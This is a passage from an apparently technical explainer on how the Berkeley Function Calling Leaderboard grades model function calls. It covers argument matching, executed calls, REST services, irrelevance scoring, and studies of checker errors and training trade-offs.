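In parallel and parallel-multiple items, the calls don't depend on each other, so their order shouldn't matter. The checker first checks that the model made the right number of calls. Then, for each stored call in turn, it goes through the model's calls from the beginning, skips those already paired, and pairs the stored call with the first one that passes all the tests above. If none passes, the whole answer fails.

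Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes the first acceptable pairing and never reconsiders it. It can reject a correct answer. Suppose an item has two stored calls, both for Boston forecasts. Call A accepts 1 or 2 for `days`, while call B accepts only 1.

| Days in the model's calls, in order | Paired with A | Paired with B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 1 | 2 | 1 | pass |
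| 1, then 2 | 1 | none, as only 2 is left | fail |

Both answers contain the same two calls, and both should pass. In the bottom row, the checker pairs A with the forecast call that should go to B. It has no step for undoing that pairing and giving A the other call, so the verdict still depends on the order of the calls.

Greedy pairing can't let a wrong answer through, because the checker passes an answer only after finding a separate matching call for every stored call. It can fail a correct answer, but only when two stored calls accept overlapping but not identical sets of calls. The Spotify calls name different artists, so no single call could satisfy both. Items like the Boston one are probably rare, though optional parameters make overlap a little more likely, since one stored call might allow a parameter to be omitted when another doesn't.

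A fix would take little computation. The four calls in an answer can be paired with the four stored ones in only 24 ways, and a program could try them all.

### Correct calls that the checker rejects

In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the checker. They were building a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it, and needed to know which models' calls were correct. They ran the leaderboard's checker on GPT-5.3-chat's answers to five sets of items, studied the calls it rejected, and wrote a more tolerant version.

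| Items | Number | Correct by the leaderboard's checker | Correct by the revised checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% |

The checker was close to useless on some of the other datasets. A score of exactly zero suggests that it couldn't handle the format of the data, whatever the model did. On its own items the gap was only 2.6 points. The revised checker accepted 67 of the about 373 calls that the original had rejected, or about 18%, and rejected 6 that the original had accepted.

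The most striking failures involve nested structures. One function took the login details for two services, each in its own inner object. The call failed even though the model's arguments matched the stored answer exactly. The function document gave the parameter's type as `object`, the standard name in JSON, but the checker's table lists this type only as `dict`, so the program crashed. Llama Stack's port catches such a crash and records it as "Invalid syntax", which makes it look like the model's mistake. Agarwal and colleagues added the missing names and wrote a comparison that checks nested objects level by level. Function documents written for the leaderboard presumably use `dict`, so this fault probably mainly affected imported data.

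Lists of lists caused a related failure. A function for finding common elements took three lists of numbers, and again the model's argument was identical to the stored one. The checker treated the three lists as alternative answers and required the model's whole argument to equal one of them, so it could never match. Judging by the port's code, an extra pair of brackets around the stored answer would have worked, so the fault lies as much in how the dataset stored its answers as in the comparison.

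The checker also requires list items to be in the same order as the stored answer, even when order doesn't matter. A search for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" failed because the stored answer listed them in reverse. A list of courses and grades would fail for the same reason. The revised checker ignores order in lists of this kind, but order matters for some parameters. In the Ottawa item, it would treat `[-75.6972, 45.4215]` as equal to `[45.4215, -75.6972]`, even though the swapped coordinates are in Antarctica.

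Another call left out `page`, a parameter whose description gave 0 as the default. The stored answer contained `page=0` and no empty string, so the call failed the check even though it would have done the same thing. The revised checker reads the default from the description. In the leaderboard's own data, an author could prevent this failure by adding the empty string. People who built other datasets had no reason to follow that convention, which may account for many of the rejected calls on those datasets.

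Agarwal and colleagues overstate how strictly the checker compares text. They say it doesn't normalise spaces or punctuation, but the code normalises both. In one example, they attribute a failure to a capital letter in "Office conference room", but the checker ignores capitalisation. The call would still have failed, because it also contained "15 June" where the answer had "15th June". A final `Z`, which marks a time as universal time, is also enough to make a correct timestamp fail.

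For phrases of several words, the revised checker falls back on a small language model, DistilBERT, which converts each phrase into a list of numbers, and counts two phrases as equal if their lists are similar enough. This would help with "15th June", but it could also accept phrases with similar wording but different meanings. So some of the 67 overturned rejections may have been correct. Agarwal and colleagues checked their program with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a model as judge, but the 67 and the 6 count disagreements between two programs, not errors as judged by people.

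Even a gap of 2.6 points is larger than the 2.4 points between first and fifth place in the rows that *Hammer* copied from the leaderboard in September 2024. The checker's strictness wouldn't change the ranking if every model lost the same number of points to it. But a model that usually writes "NYC", or puts keywords in its own order, would lose more than one that usually writes answers the way they are stored. GPT-5.3-chat's answers alone can't show how much this loss varied between models, and the overall scores of 2024 also depended on items that the AST checker didn't grade.

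### Mistakes in the stored answers

A checker can be only as accurate as its stored answers. Agarwal and colleagues found errors in the stored answers of ConFETTI, a set of conversations between people acting as users and assistants. They had GPT-5 flag answers that looked wrong, and a person then accepted, rejected or edited each proposed correction. They changed 71 of the 506 answers. In 21 cases a parameter had the wrong value, as when a user asked about a savings account and the stored answer contained the number of the current account. In 14 cases the answer called the wrong function.

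They also changed the requests in 86 items, nearly always because the stored answer contained a year that the request hadn't given. For example, a user might ask to "fly on the 25th of December" when the stored answer required 25 December 2023, so a model that chose another year would fail. Altogether, they changed 27% of the dataset.

That rate doesn't apply to the leaderboard, whose early items were single requests and easier to annotate than a conversation. But the same kinds of mistake can occur in any hand-checked set. If the reference answer is wrong, exact comparison fails every model that gets the item right and passes any model that happens to repeat the mistake.

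*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from τ²-Bench, which tests models in simulated customer service. The user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the model gave the total, $708. It also made all five expected calls, but it failed because the benchmark checked for the figure 1628, which included flights the user was cancelling.

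### A program or a model as judge

A tester could instead give a language model the request, the function document and the call, and use it to check whether the call does what the user wanted. The model would presumably accept "NYC", and no one would have to list alternatives in advance.

Agarwal and colleagues tried a model judge for their router and gave it up because it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often passed calls in which a value was subtly wrong. They give no error rate, and they still used a model judge as one of the checks on their own program. But this weakness would be serious in a function-calling test, where a single wrong digit can make a call wrong. A judge that accepts variants such as "NYC" may also accept a wrong account number. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, tested GPT-4o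 alongside an AST comparison to see whether it could check calls precisely. They also gave GPT-4o the stored answer, which left it less to decide. Their AST comparison used placeholders for values with no single right answer and skipped them.

A program has the great advantage of always giving the same output the same verdict. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark with a model as judge, 23 times with the same settings and the same model under test. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The judge writes new criteria for each task on every run, so the same answer may pass on one run and fail on another. The model under test also gave different answers each time, so checking with a program would have removed only part of the 18.9-point spread.

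A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, and Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit of 496 tasks is the best available measure of how often. Three experts reviewed what the model had done in each task and decided whether it had succeeded. The team then compared those decisions with the benchmarks' verdicts.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks | Verdicts that experts disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | checks on a database and on the reply's text | 112 | 9.8% |
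| MCP-Atlas | model as judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL, fourth version | checks on calls and on a simulated system | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | model as judge | 95 | 30.5% |

The 20% figure for BFCL comes from an audit of its ordinary, deterministic checking, though Patel and colleagues wrongly attribute it to a mode in which a language model judges the answers. The figure is therefore evidence against checking by program, not against model judges. Of the two benchmarks that used a model judge, one did better than BFCL and the other did worse, but each benchmark had different tasks, so the table doesn't show which method is more accurate.

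The figure is also weak evidence about the leaderboard of early 2024, which had no simulated system. The BFCL failures that Vaghasiya and colleagues break down come from 50 multi-turn tasks, in which the model's calls change a simulated system, such as a set of files, and the checker compares its final state with the expected one. Of 25 failures, 20 were state mismatches, and some of these were harmless differences, such as a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request. The 73 disagreements that Agarwal and colleagues found among 2,351 verdicts, about 3%, are a closer guide to the early leaderboard's single-turn items, even though they come from comparing two programs.

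Vaghasiya and colleagues also have their own benchmark to promote, Tool-Veritas. A program checks the facts, such as whether a file now exists, and a model judges only matters like the quality of the reply. The model can't overturn a failed check. They report that the benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and that in the other 19 it failed work the experts would have passed. They used their own tasks, so the results are not directly comparable with BFCL's.

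For calls like those in the early leaderboard, a tester could instead let the program decide everything except text values missing from the list of accepted values, and have a person or a model review only those. "NYC" would go to review, while `days="3"` would fail because the function expects a number. If the reviewer approved a value, the tester could add it to the list and rescore every model, so the verdicts would remain repeatable.

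## Checking a call by running it

Some items in the first release came with a working function, and the leaderboard graded them by running the model's call. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues, 2024), an IBM paper that introduces a model trained for function calling, reports a total of 1,700 test items. So the 1,700 "functions" in *Granite Code Models* were items, which leaves about 310 for the executable sets.

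*APIGen* (2024), a paper about generating training data for function calling, describes running the call as going "a step further" than AST checking. Running it does add the requirement that the call work. But this check looks only at the result, so it can miss mistakes that comparing the arguments would catch.

### From call to result

An executable item contains a request, a function document, a reference call and a rule for comparing results. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's collection of ready-made tests, reproduces the item about the biased die. The item's reference call is the correct answer given earlier, `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and its rule is `exact_match`. The item has no lists of accepted values.

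The grading program works in four steps:

1. It extracts the call from the model's output.
2. It runs the call and keeps the result.
3. It gets the result of the reference call.
4. It compares the two results under the item's rule.

There are 15,504 ways to place five sixes among 20 rolls. With a 60% chance of a six on each roll, each way has a probability of 0.6⁵ × 0.4¹⁵, so the function returns:

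15,504 × 0.07776 × 0.00000107374 ≈ 0.0013

A model that writes the same call passes because the call returns the same number. If the model instead uses the probability for a fair die, `p=1/6`, the call returns about 0.129 and fails. A call that crashes also fails because it returns no result to compare.

### Right calls with different arguments

The same question has another correct answer. If a six comes up with probability 0.6, some other number comes up with probability 0.4, and exactly five sixes in 20 rolls means exactly 15 other numbers. A model could therefore count the other outcome:

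```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)
```

There are also 15,504 ways to place 15 outcomes among 20 rolls, and the formula multiplies the same powers as before, so the result is again about 0.0013. AST checking would reject this call because its arguments are 15 and 0.4 instead of 5 and 0.6.

| Call | Result | Comparing arguments | Comparing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6` | 0.0013 | pass | pass |
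| `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` | 0.0013 | fail | pass, up to rounding |
| `n=20, k=15, p=0.6` | 0.0746 | fail | fail |
| `n=20, k=5, p=1/6` | 0.1294 | fail | fail |

The second row depends on rounding because computers store most decimals approximately. Multiplying the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the answer. If `exact_match` means strict equality, a correct call fails when its result differs in even the sixteenth digit.

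Few models are likely to answer the dice question this way, but other equivalent calls are more common. A weather service would probably return the same forecast for "NYC" as for "New York". A call that leaves out `page` gives the same result as one with `page=0` if the function's default is 0. Running the call would prevent several of the false rejections that led Agarwal and colleagues to rewrite the AST checker.

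Running a call doesn't prevent every harmless difference from being marked wrong. In the fair-die item that Popescu and colleagues print, `p=0.167` gives 0.1299 and the reference call gives 0.1294, so an exact comparison of the results fails the call with the rounded value. A rule that allowed a 1% difference would pass it.

The Inspect Evals port uses only the simple executable items, and according to its description, the model must supply the function's parameters. The port therefore seems to compare arguments on these items instead of running the calls. If so, it would mark the call with `k=15` and `p=0.4` wrong.

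### Wrong calls with the right result

Suppose a user asks for the chance of winning exactly four of ten games, with an even chance in each. A model confuses wins with losses and writes `k=6`:

```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=10, k=6, p=0.5)
```

The function returns 0.205, which is also the chance of winning exactly four, so the call passes even though the model misread the request. Unlike the call with `k=15` and `p=0.4`, this one switches only one of the two values, and it gives the right number only because the games are even. If the chance of winning each game were 60%, the same mistake would give a different number and the call would fail.

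Rounding makes this worse. Computers store powers of one half exactly, so the two results agree to the last digit and a strict equality check is certain to pass this wrong call. The same check might fail the correct call about the biased die because of rounding.

*FormaT5* (2023), a paper on formatting tables automatically, describes the same problem. For example, a rule that formats cells starting with "D12" and a rule that formats cells containing "D12" anywhere give the same result if "D12" appears only at the start of cells. The paper therefore reports rule matches and result matches separately.

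Functions that look things up have the same weakness. If a user wants hotels under $200 and the model writes a limit of $250, the result is the same whenever no hotel costs between $200 and $250. If the reference search finds nothing, many wrong searches will match its empty result.

Programmers normally reduce this risk by running code on several inputs. A function call contains its inputs, so each item gives only one result. The tester can still choose inputs that expose likely mistakes, as in the biased die example, where changing only `k` to 15 raises the result from 0.0013 to 0.0746.

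### Results that change

Exact comparison works for the binomial function because its result depends only on its arguments, but it can fail for an exchange rate, which may change between the model's call and the reference call. Each item stores its own comparison rule, so a tester can use a looser one where needed.

| Comparison | Functions it suits | Example | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
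| Results are equal | fixed calculations and stable facts | binomial probability | a wrong call that happens to give the same result |
| Numbers differ by no more than a set percentage | figures that drift | exchange rate | a wrong call with a similar result |
| Results have the same structure | replies whose contents change | product search | a successful search for the wrong thing |

A percentage tolerance has to be wide enough to allow normal changes but narrow enough to catch mistakes. For example, if $100 buys 92 euros or 89 Swiss francs, a 5% tolerance would pass a model that converted the money into francs when the user had asked for euros.

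Comparing structure is looser still. It checks, for example, that both replies are lists of products and that each product has a name and a price. A search for kettles would pass even if the user wanted headphones. Passing shows that the service could answer the model's request, but not that the request matched what the user wanted. AST checking would easily catch the wrong search term.

### REST items and outside services

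The looser comparisons matter most for the REST items, where a model has to write a request to a real web service. A benchmark can include its own binomial function, but it can't include Yahoo Finance. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a guide to running the benchmark on NVIDIA's software, lists the services behind the REST and other executable items:

| Key | What the services supply |
|---|---|
| RapidAPI | Yahoo Finance data, Amazon data, Urban Dictionary entries, Covid-19 figures and time zones by location |
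| Exchange Rate API | exchange rates |
| OMDB API | film data |
| Geocode API | coordinates of places |

Five of the services here are available through RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. The tester can use one API key (a code that identifies the account making a request) for all five, but has to subscribe to each separately. All five have free tiers.

Free tiers usually limit how many requests an account can make, and a leaderboard that tests dozens of models has to repeat every REST item for each one. Running the reference call at the same time doubles the requests. The tester can instead save the reference result and reuse it, but some results, such as exchange rates, soon go out of date.

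The maintainers had to update their reference material after the September 2024 release. SourceForge's copy of the project's release notes, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025), lists a change to the "Executable Ground Truth for REST Category". People who ran the test before and after that change may have graded the same output differently.

Other benchmarks had similar trouble. *ParaTool* (2026), a paper on teaching tools to language models, describes three problems with tests like ToolBench that use real online services: a service can go offline, a tester can reach a quota, and a service can change the format of its replies. A later benchmark, StableToolBench, replaced the real services with a server that gives saved or simulated replies. This makes scores much easier to reproduce, though a simulated reply may differ from the real one.

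*ParaTool* also lists running the calls as one of the features that make BFCL's scores more reproducible. This fits the binomial item, which gives the same result every time, but not the REST items, which have the same three problems as ToolBench.

### IBM's criticisms

In 2024, Abdelaziz and colleagues found "significant brittleness" in the REST category. They attributed it to unavailable services and limits on the number of calls. Either problem could cause a model to fail even when it had written a correct request.

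They don't say how many items this affected, but a small number could have changed the ranking. Their own model, Granite-20B-FunctionCalling, tied for fourth place with Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2 at 84.71. The next model, Llama-3-70B, scored 83.88, a gap of 14 answers out of 1,700. Granite would have fallen to sixth place if an outage had caused 15 of its correct answers to be marked wrong.

The criticism is more credible because IBM had little to gain from it. Its Granite model ranked fourth on the executable items and eighth on the AST items, so giving the executable items less weight would probably have lowered its rank.

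Abdelaziz and colleagues also questioned how well the Java and JavaScript items tested a model's command of each language's syntax, such as how a program creates an object and then uses it. They gave no examples of wrong verdicts, but the AST checker supports their concern, since it expects named arguments, which neither language has. Compiling or running the call would be a better test of syntax.

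The maintainers later reworded the Java and JavaScript questions for clarity, according to the release notes on SourceForge. The clearer wording may have helped, but it wouldn't have changed the notation that the checker required. The notes don't connect either this change or the REST update to IBM's comments.

### How similarly the two methods ranked models

Abdelaziz and colleagues also copied the leaderboard's scores as of 25 June 2024 for the best version of each of 15 leading models. The ranks in this table compare only those 15 models.

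| Model | AST score | AST rank | Executable score | Executable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.31 | 1 | 89.50 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (January preview) | 91.22 | 2 | 88.10 | 2 |
| Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2 | 89.38 | 3 | 81.55 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.92 | 4 | 83.32 | 6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.74 | 5 | 85.32 | 5 |
| FireFunction-v2 | 86.44 | 6 | 80.26 | 8 |
| Functionary-Medium | 85.61 | 7 | 75.71 | 11 |
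| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 84.11 | 8 | 86.50 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 83.76 | 9 | 73.47 | 14 |
| Command R+ | 83.60 | 10 | 86.74 | 3 |
| Functionary-Small | 83.55 | 11 | 76.31 | 10 |
| DBRX-Instruct | 66.62 | 12 | 74.92 | 12 |
| Nexusflow-Raven-v2 | 65.19 | 13 | 73.89 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | 64.73 | 14 | 60.01 | 15 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 61.09 | 15 | 80.04 | 9 |

The same models rank first and second in both columns. Of the 105 pairs of models, 80 are in the same order in both. With two unrelated rankings, about half the pairs would be.

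Some of that agreement comes from the large gap between the eleventh and twelfth models on the AST items. Among the first 11 models, 38 of the 55 pairs (69%) are in the same order in both columns, so a developer choosing between two of these models could have chosen differently by looking at the other column.

Command R+ and Functionary-Small show how large the difference could be. Their AST scores were almost identical, at 83.60 and 83.55, but Command R+ led by more than 10 points on the executable items. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, since the margin for a score based on 310 items is about 4 points. (The margin would be wider if the column gave small categories the same weight as large ones.)

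Snowflake Arctic had the biggest gap between its two scores, coming last on the AST items with 61.09 but scoring 80.04 on the executable ones. Ten of the 15 models did worse on the executable items, so those items weren't simply easier.

The two methods graded different items, so the table can't show whether Snowflake wrote many calls that worked but didn't match the stored arguments. The AST score included Java and JavaScript, and the executable score depended partly on outside services. To isolate the effect of the method, a tester would have to grade the same answers both ways. The executable items would allow this, since each reference call contains arguments to compare.

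In *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese language models, the executable score rose smoothly with the models' size, while overall accuracy didn't. This is another reason to look at the executable column, but it doesn't show that running calls measures ability better than AST checking does, because the overall score also includes irrelevance items.

Meta's models improved with size on both measures. *ChatGLM* gives Llama-3-8B an AST score of 59.25 and an executable score of 70.01. The 70-billion-parameter version in IBM's table scored 28 points higher on AST and 15 points higher on the executable items. Size predicted scores poorly across developers, since IBM's 20-billion-parameter Granite beat Llama-3-70B on the executable items.

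### The end of the executable categories

The executable categories remained after the first two releases. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a Brazilian language model, describes AST and executable items alongside multi-turn tests. The categories still existed on 4 January 2025, when release notes on SourceForge listed a change that skips them if the tester has no API keys for them.

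The tests that ran calls had probably disappeared by August 2025. *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the PyPI download page for the project's software, gives instructions for version 2025.8.5. The instructions include setting up keys to the commercial models under test but don't mention keys for services such as Yahoo Finance. This evidence is indirect, since the maintainers could have put the instructions for service keys elsewhere.

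*BFCL-v4*, a guide to running version 4 of the leaderboard with the testing tool EvalScope, lists all 22 of that version's tasks and includes no executable or REST category. EvalScope installs release 2025.10.27.1 of the leaderboard software, so the leaderboard had stopped scoring those categories by late October 2025.

The maintainers' reason for removing executable items they had already built is less clear. Patil and colleagues claim that AST checking scales better, but that explains only why they preferred it.

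Maintenance is the most likely explanation. The REST items needed accounts, quotas and updated reference answers, and IBM had found them unreliable. Letting testers skip the executable items also created a problem. According to the August 2025 instructions on PyPI, any category a tester hadn't run counted as zero in the summary scores. If the same rule applied in January, the same model would have got a lower overall score from a tester without the keys than from one with them.

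These problems don't explain why the maintainers removed items like the binomial one, which needed no outside service. They may have done so to keep the scoring simple, or because the AST items already covered the same four categories.

Implementations of the benchmark didn't all drop the executable categories at once. EvalScope's *bfcl v3* describes a port of version 3 with no executable group. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, a guide to the same benchmark, still offers executable and REST tasks for version 3, as well as a variant called `bfclv3_ast`. Two scores labelled "BFCL version 3" can therefore cover different items, and comparing them requires checking whether both testers ran the executable ones.

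Without the executable items, a single-turn call no longer had to work to pass. AST checking never runs the function, so it can't detect a function document that describes the function wrongly or a reference call that would crash. Running the reference call before testing any model exposes both faults.

The leaderboard still runs calls in its multi-turn tests, but it runs them on a simulated system that can start from the same state each time and doesn't depend on an outside company.

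Version 4 also made the leaderboard depend on outside services again. Its web-search tasks use SerpAPI, a paid search service, and according to EvalScope, a tester without enough credit may get zero on all of them. These tasks belong to a group that makes up 40% of the overall score, so running out of SerpAPI credit could now lower a model's score far more than a failed REST request did in 2024.

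## Relevance detection: when no call is right

AST checking and executable checking both start from a reference call, but an irrelevance item has none. Its prompt contains one or more functions that can't do what the user wants, so the model should not call any of them.

*Hammer* gives a toy example. The user asks, "What is 1 + 2?", and the only function in the prompt is `mult(int a, int b)`, which multiplies two numbers. The correct answer is an empty list, `[]`.

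The same problem arises with real assistants. A shop might give its customer-service assistant functions for tracking orders, and a customer might ask about tomorrow's weather. If the model calls an order function anyway, the shop's software will run it.

### The pass rule

Meta's *precommit local run*, another revision of the Llama Stack port, contains the scoring rule. The program tries to parse the model's output as a list of calls. The item passes if parsing fails or the list is empty, and fails if the list contains any call.

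Here is how the rule treats some possible outputs for the toy item in prompted mode:

| Model's output | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | pass | the list is empty |
| "I can't add numbers with this function." | pass | the parser can't read it as a call |
| "The answer is 3." | pass | the same |
| "The answer is 4." | pass | the same |
| `mult(a=1, b=2)` | fail | it is a call |
| `add(a=1, b=2)` | fail | it is a call, though the prompt has no such function |
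| `mult(a=1, b=2` | pass | the missing bracket makes it unreadable |
| "Here is the function call: `mult(a=1, b=2)`" | pass | the opening words make it unreadable |

The last two verdicts are wrong, because in both cases the model tried to call `mult`. The model earns the point here because of opening words that would lose it the point on an ordinary item. Software that searches the text for calls might well find the call after them and run it.

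A stricter program could fail any output that contains a function name followed by an opening bracket. That would catch both broken calls and still pass nearly every refusal.

### Two names that are easy to confuse

This category's name was "relevance detection" in the first release and became "irrelevance" in the second. The second release also added a new set of items under the name "relevance", where the model should make at least one call. An early "relevance" score therefore corresponds to the later "irrelevance" column.

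*Hammer* lists "function relevance detection" in its description of the benchmark, but its copy of the leaderboard has separate columns for irrelevance and relevance. The distinction between the two matters for a model like FireFunction-v1, which scored 68.55 on irrelevance and 95.12 on relevance.

Meta's code refers to three sets: `irrelevance`, `live_irrelevance` and `live_relevance`. The two "live" sets contain the user-contributed prompts from the second release. There is no curated relevance set.

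A relevance item passes if the output contains at least one readable call. An empty list doesn't count. The program doesn't check which function the model called or what values it supplied, so if the toy prompt contained `add`, the call `add(a=700, b=-3)` would pass. A relevance score therefore shows how often a model made a readable call, whether or not the call was correct.

The relevance set was also small. Every relevance score in *Hammer*'s copy of the leaderboard is a multiple of 1/41, which implies 41 items. Each item is worth 2.4 points, and a score of 85% has a margin of sampling error of about 11 points either way.

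### Models that never call, and models that always do

A model that can't write a readable call will pass every irrelevance item. These rows from *Hammer*'s 20 September 2024 copy of the leaderboard show this happening. The "simple" column gives the AST score.

| Model and mode | Simple | Irrelevance | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-2-Theta-Llama-3-70B, native | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-7B, prompted | 2.40 | 96.95 | 0.00 |
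| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 76.98 | 83.46 | 51.22 |
| GPT-4 (January preview), prompted | 78.82 | 61.35 | 97.56 |
| Mistral Large, native, "auto" | 68.28 | 48.93 | 78.05 |
| Mistral Large, native, "any" | 81.01 | 0.34 | 100.00 |

The Hermes model had the only perfect irrelevance score on the list, but it scored zero in all eight call categories, four of them AST and four executable. The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 58.53 on simple items, so the larger model's zeros probably came from output that the checker couldn't read. Its irrelevance score doesn't show whether it could judge when a call was needed, because a program that printed nothing would have received the same scores.

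The two Mistral rows show the opposite case. In Mistral's interface, the "any" setting requires the model to call a function, while "auto" lets it choose. All four Mistral models tested with "any" scored below 1% on irrelevance and 100% on relevance. Mistral Large still ranked higher overall with "any" (14th) than with "auto" (23rd), because its calls were more often correct and irrelevance was only one part of the overall score.

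Faults in the test itself can also produce high irrelevance scores. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 33 tool-use benchmarks in *ToLeaP* and found several such faults in other projects' code. SealTools had a length limit of 256 that cut off many responses, and T-Eval had a mistyped marker in its prompt template for Llama 2 models. Faults like these lower a model's score on ordinary calls, but on an irrelevance item the model gets the point when its call breaks off halfway, because the call is unreadable.

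The relevance column exposes these cases. Suppose a model makes a call on a fixed share *p* of prompts, regardless of the request. It scores 1 − *p* on irrelevance and *p* on relevance, so the two scores add up to 100%. This includes a model that never calls, which scores 100% on irrelevance and 0% on relevance, and a model that always calls, which scores the reverse. Only a total well above 100% shows that the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

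By this measure, GPT-4 (158.9) did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.7). Claude had the higher irrelevance score but made a call on only 21 of the 41 relevance items. IBM's Granite-20B-FunctionCalling had the highest total on the list, 167.6. Llama-3-8B in prompted mode got 100.9, so it decided whether to call no better than chance, even though it scored 58.53 on simple items. With only 41 relevance items, small differences between these totals mean little.

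A reader needs the scores from the four call categories, as well as the total, to judge whether the calls were any good.

### Training for calls can weaken abstention

The developers of the Hammer models ran into this problem while fine-tuning small models on 60,000 examples of function calls published with *APIGen*. As the models got better at making calls, they got worse at recognising when no function fitted.

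One likely cause is unbalanced training data. If nearly every example with functions in the prompt ends in a call, a model can learn to call a function whenever the prompt includes any.

To correct this, the Hammer team took 7,500 of the training examples, removed the right function from each list and replaced the answer with an empty list. The requests stayed the same, so the model couldn't tell from the request alone whether to make a call and had to compare the request with the available functions.

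The team also tested how many no-call examples to use. They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct several times on 10,000 examples, varying the share of no-call examples, and ran the leaderboard's tests on each version. A larger share improved abstention but weakened function calling. The best overall score came at a share of about 10%, close to the 11% produced by adding 7,500 no-call examples to the original 60,000.

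This is direct evidence of a trade-off, at least for one small model. The team chose the 10% figure by its effect on the leaderboard's own test items, so it suits that mix, and they warn that other models and datasets may need a different share.

*Hammer* also gives scores for five models before and after the full training:

| Starting model | AST average | Irrelevance | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
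| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.47 → 78.70 | 61.31 → 72.87 | 97.56 → 92.68 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 25.43 → 69.59 | 66.56 → 68.66 | 29.27 → 90.24 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 41.44 → 65.52 | 22.91 → 72.18 | 92.68 → 92.68 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 1.60 → 76.84 | 99.51 → 67.14 | 0.00 → 100.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct | 0.21 → 67.52 | 100.00 → 57.93 | 0.00 → 90.24 |

The two DeepSeek models lost 32 and 42 points on irrelevance after training, even though both became far better models. Before training, they made almost no correct calls, so they had no calls to withhold when none of the functions was relevant. Judged by irrelevance alone, they would seem to have become much worse.

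The Qwen models improved at both function calling and irrelevance detection, but the table can't show how much the 7,500 examples contributed, because the training also included the 60,000 original examples and function masking. Function masking replaces the names of functions and parameters with random strings so that the model has to rely on their descriptions.

A comparison with Salesforce's xLAM models gives less support for the added examples. According to *Hammer*, xLAM also started from DeepSeek-Coder and trained on the original 60,000 examples. The larger xLAM model scored 79.76 on irrelevance, against 67.14 for the Hammer version, and the smaller one scored 61.21 against 57.93. The larger Hammer version scored higher on relevance, with 100 against 80.49, so it may just have been more likely to make calls. The evidence for the added examples comes mainly from the experiment with different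 shares.

A later experiment suggests that better training can avoid most of the trade-off. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) compared three ways of training two small NVIDIA models. The baseline used existing function-calling datasets. The second version added examples where the model should ask a question or decline. The third started from the baseline and applied preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of right and wrong responses. In the table, "calls" is AST accuracy on the leaderboard's user-contributed items.

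| Training | 4B: calls | 4B: irrelevance | 8B: calls | 8B: irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.9 | 41.1 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| With added no-call examples | 51.7 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| With response pairs | 54.0 | 77.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

Adding examples in the ordinary way reproduced Hammer's trade-off. Using response pairs instead more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's irrelevance score without lowering its score on calls, but the smaller model still lost almost 4 points on calls. The researchers had included many pairs where the right response was a call to keep the models from becoming too cautious.

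### Errors on the 240 curated items

Greenstein and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and their three fine-tuned copies of it on the first release's irrelevance items and counted the errors. The "correct calls" column here combines the four Python call categories, weighting each by its number of items.

| Training data | Correct calls | Wrong calls on 240 irrelevance items |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.2% | 237 |
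| Their own | 83.4% | 17 |
| ToolACE | 73.6% | 11 |
| APIGen | 72.2% | 6 |

The original model made a call on all but three irrelevance items. Training on any of the three sets, each of which contained some no-call examples, eliminated most of these errors. The trained model with the best calls made the most errors on irrelevance items, which fits the trade-off in *Hammer*. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference between 17 and 11 errors could be due to chance.

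The original model's score also depends heavily on the test setup. It passed 1.3% of the items here, while Ross and colleagues report 40.0% for the same model on the second release's irrelevance items. The two sets only partly overlap, but such a wide gap suggests that the prompt or the calling mode also affected the scores.

In one failed item, the user wrote, "Find out about traffic laws in Texas." The prompt offered a function named `lawsuit_search`, and the model trained on the researchers' own data called it. Both involve the law, but a search for court cases won't return the traffic code. Greenstein and colleagues write that the errors generally involved a function whose name or parameters resembled the request.

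Models that scored high on these items did much worse on other data. The researchers tested each trained model on no-call examples from the other two training sets, using a language model to compare each response with the reference answer. The models got between 28.5% and 69.4% of these examples right, compared with 92.9% to 97.5% of the leaderboard's items. In some of the training-set examples, the model should hold off for a different reason, such as the user leaving out a required detail.

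### Newer and larger models

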